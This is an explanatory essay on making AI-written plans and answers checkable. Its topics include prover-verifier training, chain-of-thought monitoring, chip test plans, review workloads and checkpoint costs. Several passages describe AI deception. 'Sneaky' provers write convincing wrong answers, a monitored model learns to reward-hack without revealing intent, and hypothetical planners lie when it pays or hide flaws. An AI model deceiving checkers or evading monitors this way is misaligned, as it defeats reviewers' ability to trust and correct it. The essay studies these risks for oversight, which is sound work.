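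Written predictions also give the reviewer a track record to check. If a planner's errors are honest, some results should be better than forecast and some worse. Suppose 40 of its forecasts were wrong, and 30 of those errors had made the plan look better than it was. If errors in either direction were equally likely, an imbalance at least that large in the planner's favour would occur only about once in 900 times. This check works only for a planner whose earlier plans have finished, and it gives no protection against one that forecasts accurately until it has enough to gain by lying.

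## What it costs to make AI output checkable

Making a chip testable takes extra silicon and some speed, but the chip still does the same work. An AI model that learns to give checkable answers, however, may give fewer correct ones. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax, and have measured it mainly on school mathematics, where every problem has a known answer.

### Training a model to convince a weaker checker

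*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a team at OpenAI first trained a large language model on school problems, rewarding only right answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem several ways and ended up largely unintelligible. The team gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many mistakes on these solutions as on those from a less heavily trained model.

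The team then added a checker, the verifier, trained with about a thousandth of the compute used for the larger model, the prover. Training alternated between the two. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier rounds. The prover then received one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned a reward for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. The sneaky solutions went into the verifier's next round of training, so the same trick soon stopped working.

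Sneaky solutions serve the same purpose as the artificial faults that programmers plant in code to check that their tests catch errors. The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution worked out Shawna's age correctly but then gave 5 × 9 as 36. A later one's only mistake was to calculate Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15, which led to an answer of 75 instead of 45.

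Kirchner and colleagues call a prover checkable if its solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them (completeness), and if the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a model of the same kind could write (soundness). Trained networks meet these conditions only approximately, and the team could test soundness against only a few kinds of attack.

By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as they could judge the starting model's. Accuracy had also risen, but only about half as much as it did when training rewarded only correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the two accuracies as about 60 and 80 percent, a legibility tax of 20 points.

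When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. Solutions were also hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover, though accuracy was high. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier cannot check the work at all, and that one very similar to the prover makes mistakes the sneaky prover can predict, but they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

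The method also needs an answer key to identify correct solutions during training. Nobody has one for plans to change a city's water supply. A developer could train a planner on tasks with known answers and hope that it also writes checkable plans when the answers are unknown, but the experiment used only one set of school problems and did not test this.

### Solving first, explaining afterwards

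Kirchner and colleagues suggested that their tax might be too high because the model's working also had to serve as its explanation. Kim and Lee separated the two. They trained one model, the solver, only to get right answers, and a second, the translator, to rewrite each solution in a form that a small verifier could check. The translator was rewarded for convincing the verifier while keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky version of the translator was given the true answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

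| Model | Right answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older method | 22.3% |

The translator lost one right answer in 1,024 problems, while the older method lost more than half of them. Kim and Lee suggest the older method may also have done poorly because its prover had no chance to reason before writing the proof. The models were small and old, and no people took part, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would find the translated solutions easier to check. The translator also keeps the solver's mistakes, so for the 43 percent of problems that the solver got wrong, it wrote up a wrong answer in the checkable style, and the verifier has to catch the error.

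The text that a model writes while it reasons is an obvious test point because it already exists. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI monitor that read this text caught far more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only the model's actions. But a model trained hard against the monitor learned to cheat without writing down its intent. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), Apollo Research, a safety lab, reported that the model's reasoning occasionally turned, unprompted, to how its actions in training would shape future models, which nobody could have learned from its answers. Developers therefore have reason to read a model's reasoning and to avoid rewarding or punishing it. Kim and Lee's arrangement is consistent with this, since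 the verifier's scores train only the translator. However, the translation has to match only the solver's final answer, so it is not a record of how the solver got there.

### Answers that carry their own proof

Some answers are cheap to check however hard they were to find. Suppose a system reports that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, meaning the largest whole number that divides both. It also supplies two multipliers, 7 and −3:

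7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 3,234 − 3,213 = 21

Suppose a system reports that the greatest common divisor of 462 and 1,071 is 21, and supplies the whole-number multipliers 7 and −3. A checker can confirm that 21 divides both numbers, since 462 is 22 × 21 and 1,071 is 51 × 21. Any number that divides both must also divide 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071, which is 21, so no common divisor can be larger. A system that wrongly answered 7 could show that 7 divides both numbers, but it could not supply whole-number multipliers that produce 7, because every such combination of 462 and 1,071 is a multiple of 21. The checker doesn't have to trust the system or know its method. The usual way of finding the divisor also produces the multipliers with a little extra bookkeeping.

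Proof-checking programs do the same for much harder questions. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that, when answering yes-or-no questions about data, a quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer on most random inputs. Scott Aaronson, for whom the conjecture is partly named, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof was certified by Lean, a program that checks every logical step, so its correctness doesn't depend on the model's honesty or skill. Experts have also gone through the proof and understood it. With any such proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

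An open-ended plan has no equivalent of the multipliers. The claim "the water will be safe" has no agreed formal statement, and it can't be derived from known premises because it depends on the state of pipes that nobody has dug up. Some parts of a plan can be proved from the plan itself, such as a budget that adds up or a schedule in which no step starts before the ones it needs. These proofs are worth requiring because they take the planner and the reviewer so little effort. For its forecasts, a plan can only describe the measurement that would prove them wrong.

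### AI-written test plans for chips

Chip design is an intermediate case, because a trusted design exists but someone still has to decide what to test. In *Trust, but Validate the Instrument*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked three AI models to write test plans for 31 circuit designs. Each plan was a list of steps in a fixed format that set inputs, waited a number of clock ticks, and checked that an output had a given value. The researchers had prepared four altered versions of each design with weakened security, 124 in all, and planned to count how many the tests exposed. They asked each model for a plan for each design five times under each of four sets of instructions, making 1,860 requests in total.

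The service that supplied the models accepted 1,857 of the responses as correctly formatted, but only nine met the rules of the software meant to run them. The software enforced a rule about resetting the circuit that the instructions to the models had left out. Even the standard example from the researchers' trial run broke this rule. The trial had checked the format but had not run a plan.

The nine don't measure how well the models plan, and Xiao and colleagues declined to draw any conclusion about the models from them. The measuring instrument was at fault, as with Hubble's mirror. A reviewer who requires test points can avoid this by first running one known good plan through the whole process. Otherwise, an error in the requirement may be mistaken for 1,851 bad plans.

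The baseline was a simple program without AI that filled in a fixed template. Its tests exposed 36 of the 124 altered designs with 32 steps, 75 with 64 steps and 78 with 128. Going from 64 to 128 steps exposed only three more because longer tests of the same general kind rarely created the specific conditions needed to reveal the remaining changes.

*AgentDV* (Goli, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with the missing rules and expected values. Its system takes expected values for a chip's control registers from the design's own register map, a table of addresses, permissions and starting values, so the AI model doesn't have to guess them. The system discards tests that crash and shows the model which parts of the design are still untested, so the model can write tests for them. A single request to a model never produced a usable test environment. The full system, using Claude Sonnet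 4.6, took about two and a half minutes and cost $0.11 per design. On average, 80.9 percent of its runnable tests passed on the original designs, so roughly one in five would have raised a false alarm.

AI systems can also make designs easier to test. In *VeriRAG*, Qi, Du and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on circuit descriptions that each broke one of four testability rules, for example by generating a clock inside the chip that a tester cannot control from the pins. They report that the best model, OpenAI's o1, repaired 6.96 percent of 317 such designs unaided and 53.76 percent when given a similar design and its correction, plus up to five rounds of error messages from the design software. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and each design broke only one rule, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

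Qi and colleagues' definition of success matters more for plans. A repair counted only if the rule violation was gone, the design could still be built, and an equivalence checker showed that the new circuit behaved exactly like the old one. No equivalence checker exists for plans, so if a planner rewrites a plan to make it easier to review, a reviewer cannot prove that it is still the same plan. Kim and Lee's check that the final answer stayed the same is a much weaker guarantee.

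### Judging proposals before the work starts

Without test points, a reviewer has to judge a plan by reading it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models do this on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, written by Claude Opus 4.6 and scored by experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60 percent of pairs. Guessing would match them in 50 percent, and another researcher would in an estimated 77 percent. Nearly all the models' scores could be explained by guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

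Fable 5 judged 69 percent of the 74 pairs correctly when the two proposals answered different questions, but only about four of the 18 pairs in which both answered the same question. Reviewers usually face the second kind of choice, between plans for the same goal. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but Baig and colleagues saw some evidence that the models err on such pairs because they give too much weight to how well each proposal answers the question.

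Experienced people disagreed often, too. Four researchers scored each set of proposals, discussed their differences in pairs and then revised their scores. Agreement was only 53 percent before discussion. It reached 68 percent for the judgments they were most confident about afterward, and 77 percent once Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Some disagreements came from simple mistakes, such as misreading the text, that a short conversation could fix. Because the 77 percent comes from the easiest comparisons after extra work, reviewers of ordinary plans should expect to agree less.

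The test also measures agreement with people rather than success. So does *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which labels 1,099 machine-learning proposals by reviewers' scores. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) notes that judgments of ideas often flip once someone carries the ideas out. Its test therefore uses points in recorded tasks where an AI agent could have taken either of two directions, and labels the better one by what happened later. When a model trained on such judgments advised an agent, the agent's success rate on new tasks rose from 14.6 to 33.7 percent. Checkpoints in plans would produce similar records of outcomes, which could also be used to train better reviewers.

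### Can reviewers keep up?

The best evidence on reviewers' time comes from software companies, where AI already writes most of the work under review. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they go in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and by the end AI had written about 90 percent of them.

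The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The reviews changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the volume of changes had tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have a fixed amount of careful attention and to approve changes beyond that with little scrutiny.

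The company did not see an obvious drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues warn that both measures miss slow-growing problems, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain. These results also come from a single company with unusually generous AI budgets.

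He and colleagues found that AI-written changes went through no more rounds of review than other changes, though they took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to acceptance. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8 percent more rounds.

Having AI review changes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the developer survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent used AI to understand a change or guide their review, but 89 percent checked whether the AI's comments were valid, which is a new reviewing task. The paper's interviews suggest that a growing number of changes may lead teams to adopt AI review, but the survey did not support the idea that AI review makes that number manageable.

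### When a required test point pays for itself

Requiring AI-written plans to contain test points has four main drawbacks. The planner may write worse plans to make them checkable. Reviewers spend time on each test point, work waits for results, and some good plans never go ahead.

In the mathematics experiments, the loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to more than half the right answers, depending on whether the model solved the problem before writing for the checker. A planner should therefore work out its plan first, then add test points. If a step has no good test point, the planner should say so rather than replace it with a worse step that has one.

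Liang (2026) models reviewers' time in *The Novelty Bottleneck*. The model treats a task as a sequence of decisions and assumes that a person has to specify some of them, check the output and correct errors. Human effort is then proportional to the length of the task. Software that does the checking lowers the effort per decision, but a person still has to specify the unfamiliar decisions, so the total keeps growing in proportion. Liang admits that this follows almost directly from the assumptions. The useful part is a calculation of how far apart checkpoints can be. If each step of a plan succeeds with probability *p*, and the reviewer wants at least an 80 percent chance that everything since the last checkpoint is right, the interval is the largest *k* for which p^k is at least 0.8:

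| Chance that a step is right | Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints in a 1,000-step plan |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 250 |
| 99% | 22 | about 45 |
| 99.9% | 223 | about 4 |

For a given planner, the number of checkpoints still doubles when the plan doubles in length, as Liang stresses. But the table is more encouraging than that suggests, because each tenfold drop in the error rate makes checkpoints about ten times rarer.

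The error rate is hard to know. Wang (2026), an independent researcher, shows in *The Verification Tax* that an auditor who wants to detect overconfidence about as large as a system's error rate needs roughly one divided by that rate in finished cases with known outcomes. That is about 20 plans for a planner that fails once in 20, and about 1,000 for one that fails once in 1,000, which is far more than the number of times a city changes its disinfectant. Wang also proves that, in the worst case, no signal from the planner or a second model can replace known outcomes. Auditors need fewer cases if they choose which ones to check.

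A trial delays the benefits of a plan even when the plan is sound. While one district tries chloramine for six months, the rest of the city keeps drinking water with more by-products in it.

Whether these costs are worth paying depends mostly on how much damage a flawed plan does. The previous section's example had four checkpoints and 1,000 plans, 200 of them flawed. The checkpoints could not detect 30 percent of the flaws, and each one stopped one sound plan in 20 by mistake. Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewing costs £2,000 a plan, waiting costs £3,000, and each stopped plan, sound or flawed, costs £10,000 to sort out or replace.

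The checkpoints stop about 131 flawed plans and 148 sound ones. Reviewing and waiting cost £5 million, and the stopped plans another £2.8 million. Divided by 131, the total comes to about £59,000, so the requirement pays for itself if the average flawed plan would do more damage than that. Other assumptions move the figure a long way:

| Assumption | Fewer flawed plans going ahead | Total cost | Break-even damage per flawed plan |
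|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement doesn't affect the planner's accuracy | 131 | £7.8 million | £59,000 |
| Share of flawed plans rises from 20% to 22% | 124 | £7.9 million | £63,000 |
| Share rises from 20% to 40% | 63 | £8.7 million | £140,000 |
| Share rises to 22%, and 90% of flaws are invisible | fewer than 1 | £6.7 million | over £10 million |
| Accuracy unaffected, and software runs the checks for £500 a plan | 131 | £3.3 million | £25,000 |

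In the third row, the planner loses as much accuracy as Kirchner and colleagues' prover, from 80 percent right to 60. The requirement still prevents harm, but less than half as much. In the fourth row, the planner hides most of its flaws, and the small loss of accuracy cancels almost everything the checkpoints catch.

Checks that take little effort lower the threshold most, so it makes sense to require machine-checkable parts in every plan and save slow, human-reviewed test points for plans that could do serious damage. He and colleagues similarly recommend that companies decide in advance which code changes may go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

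The table leaves out the good plans that nobody proposes. If reviewers reject every plan without an early measurement, planners will learn to offer only steps with quick, visible results, and reviewers will never see a slow but better treatment or a one-off decision. Reviewers can reduce this loss by creating a separate route for such plans, in which the planner states what can't be measured in time and people take longer to decide.
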